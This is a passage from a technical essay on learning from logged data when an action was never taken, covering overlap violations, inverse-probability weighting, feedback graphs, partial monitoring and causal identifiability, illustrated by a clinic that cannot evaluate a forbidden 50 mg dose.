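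The clinic's records contain no 50 mg doses, so the formula estimates that giving everyone 50 mg would harm 0% of patients. If the clinic instead scores escaping harm as 1, the formula estimates that 0% would escape it. The same records produce a false assurance or a false alarm, depending on which outcome the clinic scores as 1. Sachdeva and colleagues saw this effect in experiments, where the method performed much worse after they shifted all rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0.

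### Two worlds with the same records

No cleverer formula can get the answer from the clinic's own records. To prove this, give each patient a hidden number $U$, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose that dose $d$ harms the patient exactly when $U<r(d)$. The rate of harm at dose $d$ is then $r(d)$. Now consider two worlds:

| | 10 mg | 20 mg | 30 mg | 50 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
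| World A | 1% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| World B | 1% | 2% | 4% | 60% |

The software cannot see $U$, so unconfoundedness holds in both worlds. In both, a higher dose never does less harm. The probability of any particular set of records is the product of three factors for each patient: how likely a patient with those characteristics is to turn up, how likely the software is to give such a patient that dose, and how likely that result is at that dose.

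The software never gives 50 mg, so every dose in the records is 10, 20 or 30 mg, and the two worlds agree on every factor. Any set of records is therefore equally likely in World A and World B, however many patients it covers.

Any estimate calculated from the records therefore has the same distribution in both worlds. Its distances from 4% and 60% always add up to at least 56 percentage points, so in at least one of the worlds it is wrong by at least 28 points on average. If a method reports a range that contains the true rate 95% of the time in each world, that range must contain both 4% and 60% at least 90% of the time. The records also never change the odds a Bayesian assigns to one world over the other.

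A model can fit the records perfectly and still be wrong about an action that nobody in them took. In an example from the appendix to *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, a patient's first measurement is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second equals the first, plus 1 if the patient is treated. Nobody in the data is treated. Suppose a rule predicts that the second measurement will equal the first for untreated patients and will be 0 for treated ones. The rule is right about every patient in the data, but the true average under treatment is 1.5, not 0.

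Sachdeva and colleagues show that a learner that picks the policy with the best estimate can choose a bad one when the data don't cover some of its actions. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1, and a bad one is worth −0.7. If the bad policy takes uncovered actions 60% of the time and each gives a reward of −1, the estimate leaves out a loss of 0.6. The bad policy then also appears to be worth −0.1, and the learner may choose it even with unlimited data.

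### Which gaps more data can fill

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two ways overlap can fail. In a deterministic violation, some group of patients could not have received the action. In a stochastic violation, the group could have received it, but none of its members in the sample did. More data from the same policy can fix only a stochastic violation.

The two kinds of violation can look identical in the data. Zivich and colleagues give an example in which all 15 patients in one group took the action, so there is nobody to compare them with. Patients like these may always take it, but if each had a 1% chance of not taking it, a sample of 15 would still contain no exceptions 86% of the time. The researchers would need 299 such patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception. Even a much larger sample without exceptions could not prove that the chance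 is zero, so they also need to know how the decisions were made. The clinic can check its software's rules. If these cap the dose at 30 mg, the violation is deterministic.

More data may not fix even a stochastic violation if the records include a continuous variable, such as exact age, because almost no two patients will match. Analysts then use a statistical model to draw on information from similar patients, and the result depends on how the model defines similarity. Zivich and colleagues mention a random forest, which sorts patients into small groups. On their 15 patients, it gives usable probabilities if each group must contain at least ten people, but it can lead to division by zero if the minimum is five.

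*The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) attributes deterministic violations, which it calls structural, to a poorly defined target population, and adds that no statistical procedure can fix them. That explanation fits a study of how pregnancy affects the hearts of people who cannot become pregnant, but not the clinic's question about 50 mg, which makes sense. The clinic lacks answers only because of a rule in its software. Changing the rule would produce data, but would require giving patients the dose.

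### How to audit the records

An audit starts by estimating how likely each patient in the records was to receive the action in question. Variety among other actions doesn't make up for missing data on that one. For example, a log split evenly among doses of 10, 20 and 30 mg contains no data on 50 mg.

If software makes the choices, it can save these probabilities as it goes. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate them, which is risky. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) compared evaluation methods across thousands of simulated logs. Replacing the exact probabilities with estimates raised the failure rate of inverse-probability weighting from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, and no other problem Li tested was as harmful. Every action in these logs had a probability of at least 2%, so none of the failures came from an uncovered action.

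The next check is the average weight. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight, plus the share of the target policy's choices that the log doesn't cover, equals exactly 1. At the hospital that gave 50 mg to both groups, the average is (4,000 × 2 + 200 × 10)/10,000 = 1. If no patient with weak kidneys had received the dose, the average would be 0.8, showing that the log wouldn't cover a fifth of the target policy's choices. In the clinic's own records, the average is 0.

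A third check is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$. It gives roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information. The hospital's 4,200 patients on 50 mg count as about 2,780. If only ten patients with weak kidneys had got 50 mg, each would have a weight of 200, and the 4,010 patients on the dose would count as only 240. A single harmed patient among the ten would then add two percentage points to the estimate.

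The effective sample size can't replace the average weight. If no patient with weak kidneys had got 50 mg, the remaining 4,000 would all have the same weight, and the effective sample size would be 4,000, the highest possible. It also depends on accurate probabilities. Li found that it ranked logs by their risk of failure fairly well when the probabilities were exact, scoring 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The score fell to 0.05 when the probabilities were badly estimated, meaning the logs that looked safest were mostly the riskiest.

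*Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* reports such figures for real patients. Some people tested for respiratory viruses also had a blood test for BNP, a marker of heart strain. The 1,767 cases with a BNP result had an effective sample size of 645. In 626 cases, the estimated chance of getting the BNP test was below 1%, and only three of those cases had a result. Capping the largest weights lowered the estimated share of positive virus tests from 10.9% to 8.5%, so the estimate depended heavily on a few patients.

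Overlap gets harder to achieve when treatment involves a series of decisions. If doctors choose between two doses every day for ten days, and are equally likely to choose either one each day, only about one patient in 1,000 will have received any particular sequence of doses.

### Why detailed records make overlap fail

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that recording more about each patient, a natural way to guard against confounding, makes overlap harder to satisfy. Fuller records better predict which treatment each patient got.

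Suppose patients who got 50 mg and patients who didn't differ by a small amount, 0.3 standard deviations, on every measurement. If the groups are equally large and the measurements are independent and normally distributed, an analyst can guess a patient's group correctly 56% of the time from one measurement and 93% of the time from 100. With 400 measurements the figure is 99.9%, which means hardly any patients had a real chance of being in the other group.

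D'Amour and colleagues work with strict overlap, which requires every patient's probability of treatment to lie between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta>0$. Under this condition, no method can predict treatment with accuracy above $1-\eta$. The clinic can therefore test overlap by using a program to predict from the records who got 50 mg. If the predictions are 97% accurate, $\eta$ is at most 0.03.

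They also derive a limit on how much the two groups can differ. For equally large groups and $p$ uncorrelated measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference between the group means is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the limit is 2.67 for one measurement, 0.27 for 100 and 0.027 for 10,000. Doctors who choose doses for medical reasons are unlikely to produce groups that similar. Strongly correlated measurements loosen the limit, because each one adds less new information.

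Some of the lost overlap may be an artefact of the analysis. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) simulates treatment decisions that depend on one hidden factor, then gives the analyst many text features instead of that factor. The estimated treatment probabilities become unstable even though the true ones have good overlap. Software that saves its own probabilities avoids this problem because the analyst doesn't have to estimate them from 400 measurements when the software used only three.

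### Overlap and exploration compared

Learning theory and causal inference both require somebody to take the action with positive probability. A learner that, with probability $\varepsilon$, picks one of $K$ actions uniformly at random gives each action a probability of at least $\varepsilon/K$ in every situation, so this exploration also gives its log strict overlap. The log also has unconfoundedness if it includes everything that influenced the learner's other choices, because the random draws don't depend on the patient's health.

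Doses given at another hospital can provide overlap if the patients are comparable, but they don't count as exploration by the learner. Overlap is also needed only for the actions the target policy would take, while a learner with a guarantee of optimal behaviour has to try everything.

Another difference is that an asymptotically optimal learner can never stop running trials, because its guarantee covers worlds in which the eighth dose acts differently from the first seven. Inverse-probability weighting assumes that patients with the same record face the same risk, whenever they are treated. If that holds, a finite set of records is enough for any chosen precision.

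Confounding makes it harder in one respect to learn from someone else's records than from one's own actions. A learner that chooses each dose itself can know why it did, but someone using another hospital's records has to assume that they include every reason for the doses that also affects the outcome, which overlap can't guarantee.

Neither requirement makes the action less dangerous. If 50 mg seriously harms 16% of patients, then the 156 harmed patients in a log were really injured. But the clinic causes no new injuries by reading about past ones, whereas a learner that explores does.

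In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) study learners that take a series of actions and receive rewards, and mathematically connect the requirements for learning from a fixed log with those for exploring efficiently. If a data set with good enough coverage could exist, standard algorithms can explore efficiently without seeing it. Several weaker kinds of coverage are enough for learning from a fixed log but not for exploring efficiently. Efficiency here refers only to the number of trials, so efficient exploration can still kill people.

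*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses exploration to fill the gaps in a log. Its learner relies on the log for the actions the log covers and experiments only with the rest, which minimizes the number of experiments. In the clinic, each of those experiments would mean giving a patient 50 mg.

### The best log is the one the clinic cannot collect

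If overlap is missing, the clinic could change its software so that future records have it. Douglas and colleagues work out which logging policy makes inverse-probability weighting most accurate, with a streaming service's recommendations as their main example. When the designer knows neither the target policy nor the rewards, choosing actions uniformly at random protects best against the worst case. With doses of 10, 20, 30 and 50 mg, this policy would give 50 mg to a quarter of the patients. If the true rate of serious harm at that dose is 16%, the policy would seriously harm about 400 of every 10,000 patients through that dose.

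More knowledge doesn't remove the problem. If the target policy is known and always gives the same dose to the same kind of patient, the most accurate log comes from following the target policy itself. To evaluate "50 mg for everyone", the clinic should give everyone 50 mg. If the target policy is random and the rewards are known too, the best logging policy is

$$\pi_0(a\mid x)\propto\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{\mu(a,x)}.$$

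Douglas and colleagues note the added benefit that this policy earns at least as much reward while collecting data as the target policy would. But $\mu$ in their example is the chance that a user likes a recommendation, whereas in the clinic's records it is the chance of serious harm. Suppose the target policy gives 30 mg and 50 mg with equal probability, and the rates of serious harm are 4% and 16% respectively. Under the formula, two thirds of patients get 50 mg, and 12% of all patients are seriously harmed, compared with 10% under the target policy.

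Giving 50 mg with a small probability doesn't help much either. If the software gave the dose to 1% of patients, the clinic would need about 5,900 patients to get its 59 trials, but those trials would harm just as many people.

Aiming for a low average error can also mislead. Douglas and colleagues point out that a log with none of the target policy's actions gives an estimate of exactly zero every time. With a small sample, that estimate can have a lower average error than a noisy estimate from a log that includes those actions. Their main analysis excludes designs that never take the target policy's actions, because these designs provide no information about the policy.

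### Answering a different question

Several methods still give valid answers when overlap fails, but to different questions. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) notes that statisticians call changing the question in this way "moving the goalposts". The simplest of these methods is trimming, which drops the patients whose treatment was nearly certain. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if a program can guess treatments with 97% accuracy, at most 30% of patients can have a probability of treatment between 0.1 and 0.9, so trimming to that range would discard at least 70%.

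Overlap weights do something similar more gradually. In *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014) weight each patient by the probability that they would have got the other treatment. If $e(x)$ is the probability of getting 50 mg, patients with record $x$ count in proportion to $e(x)(1-e(x))$, which is largest when $e(x)$ is one half and zero when it is 0 or 1. At the hospital that gives 50 mg, the weights lower the share of patients with weak kidneys from 20% to about 8%. This change alone lowers the estimated rate of harm at 50 mg from 6%, which is above the clinic's limit, to 4.2%, which is below it.

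Li and colleagues argue that advice is most useful for this population because doctors currently use both treatments in it. That is reasonable for choosing between two established treatments, but it would be dangerous for the clinic to read the 4.2% as the rate for everyone. The weighting is also no use for the clinic's own records, where $e(x)=0$ and the weight is therefore zero for every patient.

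Incremental propensity policies change the probability of treatment without fixing the treatment itself. Bonvini and colleagues multiply each patient's odds of treatment by a number $\delta$, so that a probability $e$ becomes

$$\frac{\delta e}{\delta e+1-e}.$$

With $\delta=2$, a probability of 50% becomes 67% and 10% becomes 18%, but zero stays zero however large $\delta$ is. The method therefore needs no overlap. If the clinic asks what would happen if the odds of getting 50 mg doubled, the answer is nothing, because nobody gets that dose now. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for finding the best policy of this kind. A learner that uses it can never recommend a dose to patients who had no chance of getting it.

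Sachdeva and colleagues tested methods that keep the original question but handle the uncovered actions in different ways. One scores every uncovered action as the worst possible, on the sensible grounds that a system usually avoids actions because they are bad. For the clinic, this means assuming that 50 mg harms everyone, so a false alarm would permanently rule out that dose. Another method fills the gap with a model's predictions. The error in the final estimate then depends directly on the model's errors about the uncovered actions, which can't be detected from the log.

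The recommended method limits how often a policy may take actions the data don't cover. It performed well on image labelling and credit-card data, where a wrong choice does no lasting damage. A limit of 1% would let the clinic's software give 50 mg to up to 100 of every 10,000 patients, with no evidence that the dose is safe.

None of these methods gives the clinic better evidence about whether 50 mg is safe. For that, it needs observations that would differ depending on whether 50 mg is safe or dangerous, and it may be able to get some from patients on the doses it already gives.

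## Finding safe actions that reveal what a dangerous one would do

The clinic can learn about 50 mg from patients on 30 mg only if something it can observe in them depends on what 50 mg would do. Learning theory has an exact condition for when a learner can find out about one action by taking others. It comes from work that treats the loss from an action separately from the information the action provides.

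### Feedback graphs

Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, study a learner that picks one of $K$ actions in each round. Each action has a loss between 0 and 1 in that round. The learner suffers the loss of the action it picks, but a feedback graph determines which losses it sees. If the graph has an arrow from action $i$ to action $j$, a learner that picks $i$ sees the loss of $j$. An arrow from an action to itself, called a self-loop, lets the learner see the loss it has just suffered. In the clinic's records, the only arrows are self-loops, one for each dose.

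An action is observable if at least one arrow points to it. An observable action is strongly observable if it has a self-loop or if every other action points to it. Otherwise, it is weakly observable. Alon and colleagues proved that these properties determine how fast regret grows for the best possible learner facing the worst possible losses. Regret is the learner's extra loss compared with the best single action in hindsight.

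| Feedback graph | Growth of regret over $T$ rounds | Rough size for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All actions strongly observable | $\sqrt{\alpha T}$ | 1,000 |
| All observable, some only weakly | $\delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Some action unobservable | $T$ | at least 250,000 |

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between them, and $\delta$ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal all the weakly observable ones. The last column sets both to 1 and ignores constants and logarithms, except in the bottom row, where the proof gives a regret of at least $T/4$. That proof uses two worlds with the same records, in which the unobservable action always has a loss of 0 in one and 1 in the other.

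### Apples, revealing actions and a police officer

In the apple tasting problem, a grower either discards each apple or ships it to market. Discarding a good apple or shipping a rotten one incurs a loss of 1. She tastes the apples she discards, so she learns whether shipping them would have been a mistake, but she learns nothing about the apples she ships. Discarding therefore has a self-loop and an arrow to shipping. Because discarding is the only other action, shipping is strongly observable, and regret grows only as $\sqrt T$.

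This reverses the clinic's problem, because here false assurance is the mistake that lasts. A grower who wrongly thinks that all her apples are rotten will taste them as she discards them and find out that they are good. If she wrongly thinks that they are all good, she will ship them without tasting them and never discover her mistake.

In another problem, a revealing action shows the losses of all the actions but always incurs a loss of 1. The other actions show nothing. If there are at least two of them, they are only weakly observable, and regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. To see why, suppose the learner uses the revealing action $n$ times. Its estimates of the losses are then off by about $1/\sqrt n$, so its later choices may add about $T/\sqrt n$ to its regret. The sum $n+T/\sqrt n$ is smallest when $n$ is roughly $T^{2/3}$. In a million rounds, the learner would lose about 10,000 by using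 the revealing action and about as much again through its remaining errors.

In the loopless clique, each action reveals every loss except its own. Alon and colleagues give the example of a police officer who chooses where to stand each day. Criminals who see him run away before he notices them, and in the evening he gets a report of all the crimes committed elsewhere. He can therefore learn how dangerous a street is without ever standing in it, though he never knows whether he prevented a crime or nobody had planned one. His regret is still at most $5\sqrt{T\ln K}$, which grows at the same rate as if he saw every loss.

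### Weighting by the chance of seeing a loss

Alon and colleagues achieve these rates with an algorithm called Exp3.G. It usually favours actions with low estimated losses, but with a small probability it picks at random from a set of actions chosen for what they reveal. Let $p_t(j)$ be the total probability that it takes action $j$ in round $t$. If the learner sees the loss $\ell_t(i)$, its estimate is

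$$\hat\ell_t(i)=\frac{\ell_t(i)}{P_t(i)},\qquad P_t(i)=\sum_{j\,:\,j\to i}p_t(j),$$

and otherwise the estimate is 0. The algorithm then multiplies the weight of each action by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t(i)}$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning.

Exp3.G uses inverse-probability weighting, but divides by the probability of seeing an action's loss instead of the probability of taking the action. Suppose a learner takes action A with probability 0.2 and never takes C, and only A reveals the loss of C. If that loss is 0.5, the estimate is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in a fifth of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages to the correct value of 0.5. The method only requires that the learner have a positive probability of seeing the loss of each action of interest.

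If that probability is zero, the estimated loss is always 0, like the estimated harm at 50 mg in the clinic's own records. Exp3.G would then gradually shift toward choosing the action it has no data on.

Newer algorithms follow the same principle. Lee and Yoo (2026), in *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits*, estimate the loss of an action without a self-loop only from rounds of deliberate exploration, dividing the observed loss by the probability that such a round reveals it. Finding the smallest set of actions that reveals all the others is NP-hard, so they use a fractional version that a computer can solve quickly. The algorithm's regret still grows as $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case, but only as $\log T$ when the losses come from a fixed distribution and one action is clearly best.

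A learner may also want to identify the best action regardless of how much it loses along the way. *Pure Exploration with Feedback Graphs* (Russo, Song and Pacchiano, 2025) shows that the number of rounds the learner needs depends on how often it observes each action, and only indirectly on how often it takes that action. In the paper's model, an arrow may reveal an outcome only some of the time. If every arrow did so a quarter as often, the learner would need about four times as many rounds.

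### When an action is forbidden

The learners in this theory may take any action, but the clinic's software may not give 50 mg. Extending the condition to forbidden actions takes one more step, which follows from the definitions of Alon and colleagues but is not one of their theorems.

Suppose action $f$ is forbidden. The learner never takes it, so it never receives the information that $f$'s self-loop and other outgoing arrows would have provided. The learner can therefore learn the loss of $f$ only if at least one permitted action has an arrow pointing to $f$.

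One such arrow is also enough if the losses come from a fixed distribution, because the learner can take the permitted action $n$ times and average the losses it observes for $f$. Without such an arrow, $f$ is unobservable, so no amount of data will reveal its loss.

| Feedback | Forbidden action | Can the learner find out its loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Each action shows only its own loss | any | no |
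| Apple tasting | shipping | yes, by discarding |
| Apple tasting | discarding | no |
| Revealing action | any ordinary action | yes, by the revealing action |
| Police officer | any one location | yes, from any other |

The top row describes the clinic's current situation. All its actions would be strongly observable if it could take them, but forbidding one makes that action unobservable. A ban can also make permitted actions unobservable. If the grower may not discard apples, she never tastes one, so she learns nothing about shipping either.

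Regret is no longer a good measure of success when the dangerous action is banned. If 50 mg is the best dose, software that is forbidden to give it keeps losing reward no matter how much it learns. What it learns is useful only to somebody who can lift the ban. The action that reveals the answer must also be safe, since a method that takes it 10,000 times is acceptable only if each use does little harm. It could be a dose, a laboratory test, an experiment on another variable that affects the harm, or a question to an expert.

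### When the feedback is only a clue

A blood test at 30 mg gives only indirect evidence about whether 50 mg would have harmed the patient. Partial monitoring is a framework for learning from such feedback. *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012) studies a version in which each round has a hidden outcome drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution. For each action and outcome, a loss matrix $L$ gives the loss and a feedback matrix $H$ gives the symbol the learner sees. The learner knows both matrices but sees neither the outcome nor the loss.

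The central condition is global observability. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, write it in terms of scores attached to the symbols. For any two actions $a$ and $b$, there must be scores $w$ such that, for every outcome $o$,

$$L_{ao}-L_{bo}=\sum_{c}w(c,H_{co}).$$

The learner can then take each action $c$ many times, average the scores of the symbols it sees, and add up the averages to estimate the difference in loss between $a$ and $b$. If the condition fails, regret can grow in proportion to $T$, and theorists call the problem hopeless. If it holds, regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The rate improves to $\sqrt T$ if the learner can compare neighbouring actions, roughly those that can tie for best, using only the feedback from those actions.

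A ban changes this condition in the same way as it changes a feedback graph. The forbidden action keeps its row in $L$, because its losses still matter, but its row in $H$ is useless. To compare a forbidden action $f$ with a permitted action $b$, the learner needs scores that satisfy

$$L_{fo}-L_{bo}=\sum_{c\ \text{permitted}}w(c,H_{co})\quad\text{for every }o.$$

This is also a deduction from the published condition. If no such scores exist, then by linear algebra some shift of probability between the outcomes changes the difference in loss without changing the frequency of any permitted symbol, so no amount of permitted feedback could determine that difference.

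### A blood test with two possible results

Suppose the clinic has three actions: give 30 mg, give 30 mg and measure a marker in the blood, or give 50 mg, which is forbidden. Patients are of three kinds. Tolerant patients can take either dose, sensitive patients come to serious harm only at 50 mg, and fragile patients come to serious harm at both doses. With the actions as rows and the kinds of patient as columns, in the order just given, the matrices are

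$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}\text{well}&\text{well}&\text{harmed}\\\text{low}&\text{high}&\text{harmed}\\-&-&-\end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference in harm between 50 mg and 30 mg is $(0,1,0)$. Scoring a high marker as 1 and any other result as 0 reproduces this difference exactly, so the extra harm from 50 mg equals the share of patients with a high marker. If 4% of patients come to harm at 30 mg and another 12% have a high marker, 50 mg would harm 16%. The chance that none of 59 tested patients would have a high marker is then $0.88^{59}$, or about 1 in 1,900. The blood test gives a warning similar to that from a 59-patient trial of 50 mg, while all the patients stay on a dose the clinic already uses.

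Suppose the marker stays low in sensitive patients too, so the second row of $H$ becomes (low, low, harmed). Tolerant and sensitive patients then produce the same symbols under both permitted actions. Any scores must therefore give them the same total, but the difference $(0,1,0)$ requires different totals. The clinic can't tell a population that is 96% tolerant and 4% fragile from one that is 84% tolerant, 12% sensitive and 4% fragile, although 50 mg harms 4% of patients in the first and 16% in the second.

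Sometimes a learner can choose well without resolving such a difference. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes a related problem in which a learner makes a series of decisions and does not always see its rewards. The problem counts as solvable if a single policy is best under all the reward functions the learner cannot tell apart. The clinic could choose this way if the harm at 50 mg were above 5% in both populations, but it is 4% in one and 16% in the other, which call for opposite decisions.

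### Linear and contextual versions

The linear version of partial monitoring replaces the list of outcomes with a hidden vector $\ell$, which the environment chooses in each round (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025, *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*). Action $a$ has loss $\psi_a^\top\ell$ and shows the learner $M_a^\top\ell$. The learner knows $\psi_a$ and $M_a$. Global observability means that each difference $\psi_a-\psi_b$ is a linear combination of the columns of the matrices $M_c$. The three regret rates stay the same, and feedback graphs are a special case. If some actions are forbidden, only the matrices of the permitted actions count.

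One of their examples shows that a little information about every action may not be enough. Each action reveals one number, which mixes its own loss with the average loss of all the actions. If the learner can try all three actions, the problem is easy, because it can compare any two by subtracting their numbers. If one action is forbidden, the learner gets only two numbers. Both depend partly on the forbidden action's loss, but with three unknown losses, the learner can't work out how that action compares with the others.

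*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that judges one set of items by measuring another. For instance, a bartender might work out which expensive whisky a customer would like by offering tastes of cheap ones. This generally requires each item's features to be a combination of the measurements' features.

The clinic could try this with its doses. If the rate of harm $r(d)$ is a quadratic function of the dose, the three doses it gives determine the rate at 50 mg:

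$$r(50)=3r(10)-8r(20)+6r(30)=3\%-16\%+24\%=11\%.$$

The formula also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.1 percentage points at 20 mg becomes 0.8 points at 50 mg. If the curve may also have a cubic term, the clinic learns nothing definite about the rate at 50 mg, because adding any nonzero multiple of $(d-10)(d-20)(d-30)$ to the curve changes that rate but not the rates at the three lower doses. So the arrow from the lower doses to 50 mg exists only if the assumption about the curve is true.

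Balagopalan and colleagues let the distribution of outcomes depend on a context, such as a patient's record. They also define a measure called coverage, which they explain through off-policy evaluation. It compares pairs of possible outcome distributions, using the ratio of their difference in losses to their difference in feedback. In the clinic's failed blood test, harm at 50 mg differs by 12 percentage points between the two populations, but the permitted feedback is identical, so the ratio is infinite. This is the overlap problem again, except that the data now need to cover the relevant differences in feedback rather than the action itself. Their algorithm for globally observable problems explores every action, so a learner banned from some actions would have to restrict it to the permitted ones.

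They tested a related algorithm on a form of apple tasting with language models. A service either sends the user a cheap model's answer, which is the risky action, or pays for an expensive model's answer, which the experiment treats as correct. Paying is the safe action, and it is the only way to find out whether the cheap model's answer was wrong. On 12,648 questions, their method had a lower average cost than an earlier partial monitoring method at every penalty for wrong answers that they tried.

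### When the feedback graph is wrong

These methods rely on the learner knowing what its feedback means. Real markers are imperfect, but the learner can tolerate noise if it interprets it correctly. *Online learning with noisy side observations* (Kocák, Neu and Valko, 2016) gives each arrow a weight for the quality of its feedback and still obtains regret that grows as $\sqrt T$.

Suppose the clinic believes that the marker is high in 80% of sensitive patients and 10% of tolerant ones. Let $x$ be the share of patients harmed at 30 mg and $h$ the share who are unharmed but have a high marker. The share of sensitive patients is then

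$$s=\frac{h-0.1(1-x)}{0.8-0.1}.$$

With $x=4\%$ and $h=18\%$, this gives 12%, so the clinic correctly estimates that 50 mg would harm 16%.

Now suppose the marker measures strain on the liver, but 50 mg damages the heart. The marker is high in only 10% of sensitive patients, the same as in tolerant ones. The clinic finds $h=9.6\%$, calculates that nobody is sensitive, and estimates the harm at 50 mg as 4%. With 10,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.1% to 4.9%, entirely below the clinic's limit, although the true rate is still 16%. Testing more patients would narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

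The mistake can also produce a false alarm. If nobody is sensitive but the marker is high in 30% of tolerant patients, the same formula gives an estimated harm of about 31% at 50 mg. The clinic would keep forbidding a safe dose and believe it had evidence for doing so.

Missing results can mislead a learner even if every result it sees is accurate. Cohen, Hazan and Koren (2016), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs*, construct a problem with two actions. The first always has a loss of 1/2, while the second has an average loss of 3/8 in one world and 5/8 in another. In both worlds, whichever action the learner takes, it sees a loss of 0 for the second action in 3/8 of rounds, a loss of 1 in 3/8, and nothing in the remaining quarter. The hidden losses are all 0 in the better world and all 1 in the worse one, so the learner can never tell which action is better. It could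 solve the problem if the chance of seeing a loss did not depend on the loss itself.

Records that don't distinguish a missing result from a negative one cause similar trouble. Russo and colleagues prove that no amount of data will identify the best action if rewards are 0 or 1, a failed arrow also shows 0, and the learner doesn't know how reliable the arrows are. The clinic would face this problem if its software recorded a lost blood sample as a low marker.

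One precaution is to have several arrows pointing to the same action. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers learners whose reward signals may be false in some situations. If a learner can see a situation's reward only while it is there, it has no way to check a false signal. If it can also learn about that reward from elsewhere, the reports may conflict and expose the error. But without further assumptions, the learner can't distinguish true reports from consistently false ones. A second liver marker would agree with the first and miss the same heart damage. To choose a marker that would reveal the danger, the clinic needs to know how 50 mg causes harm.

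## Identifying the effect from causal structure and other data

Besides helping the clinic choose a marker, knowing how a drug causes harm can sometimes let it use records of other patients or other treatments to calculate what 50 mg would do to its own patients. The calculation takes the place of a trial of 50 mg, but it depends on an assumption about causes that the clinic can't check from those records.

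### When assumptions leave only one answer

Suppose a hospital's records show that 3.2% of its patients got 50 mg and suffered serious harm, 40.3% got 50 mg without serious harm, and the rest got 30 mg. At least two explanations fit these records. Perhaps 50 mg would harm 4% of all patients, and the doctors gave it to 80% of those vulnerable patients, because they looked the sickest, and to 42% of the others. Or perhaps it would harm 16% of all patients, and the doctors tried to avoid giving it to the vulnerable ones, so 20% of them got it, compared with 48% of the others.

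Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, worked out what an assumption must do to rule out such pairs of stories. Let $P(x,y)$ be the share of patients who have record $x$ and would have result $y$ at 50 mg, and let $p(x,y)$ be the probability that such a patient got 50 mg. Unlimited records reveal how common each $x$ is, written $P_X$, and the product $p(x,y)P(x,y)$, but they don't reveal the two factors separately. An assumption is then a list of allowed pairs $(p,P)$. The average effect of choosing one treatment over another is identified if and only if any two allowed pairs $(p,P)$ and $(q,Q)$ meet at least one of these requirements:

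1. They give the same average result: $E_P[y]=E_Q[y]$.
2. They contain different mixes of patients: $P_X\neq Q_X$.
3. They would produce different records: $p(x,y)P(x,y)\neq q(x,y)Q(x,y)$ for some $x$ and $y$.

(A pair counts only if some allowed pair for the other treatment fits with it to make one consistent world.)

This condition is sufficient because any two pairs that fit the records have the same mix of patients and the same product, so they can meet only the first requirement, which means they agree on the average. It is also necessary. If two pairs fail all three requirements, joining each to the same pair for the other treatment gives two worlds with identical records but different effects, much like the earlier worlds in which 50 mg harmed 4% or 60% of patients.

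The two stories about the hospital fail all three requirements. Unconfoundedness would rule out both, because it requires doctors to treat vulnerable patients no differently from others with the same record.

If nobody gets 50 mg, $p$ is zero everywhere, so both products are zero and the third requirement can never help. Every allowed world with the clinic's mix of patients would then need to have the same rate of harm at 50 mg, so the clinic would have to assume the answer. The condition does let an analyst do without overlap in some groups of patients, as long as other groups got the dose.

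### A cut-off instead of overlap

Suppose a hospital scores kidney function from 0 to 100 and gives 50 mg of a drug to everyone who scores 60 or more, and 30 mg to everyone else. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Unconfoundedness holds because the score alone decides the dose, but overlap fails for every patient because each could have received only one of the two doses. Analysts usually compare patients just above the cut-off with patients just below it, which reveals the effect only for people who score about 60.

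Cai and colleagues show when such records also determine the effect for the whole population. Each treatment must cover a region of scores of at least some minimum size. If two allowed worlds have the same mix of patients but different average results, those results must also differ somewhere in every region that large. The second condition holds, for example, if the average result is a polynomial in the score. If two polynomials agree at every score from 60 to 100, their difference is a polynomial with infinitely many roots, so it must be zero everywhere. The harm among patients with healthy kidneys therefore determines the harm among patients with weak ones. According to Cai and colleagues, earlier results for the whole population required the average result to be a straight-line function of the score.

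Unlimited data would settle the matter, but the clinic may need an enormous amount. Suppose that in one world 50 mg harms 3% of patients at every score. In another, the percentage harmed is

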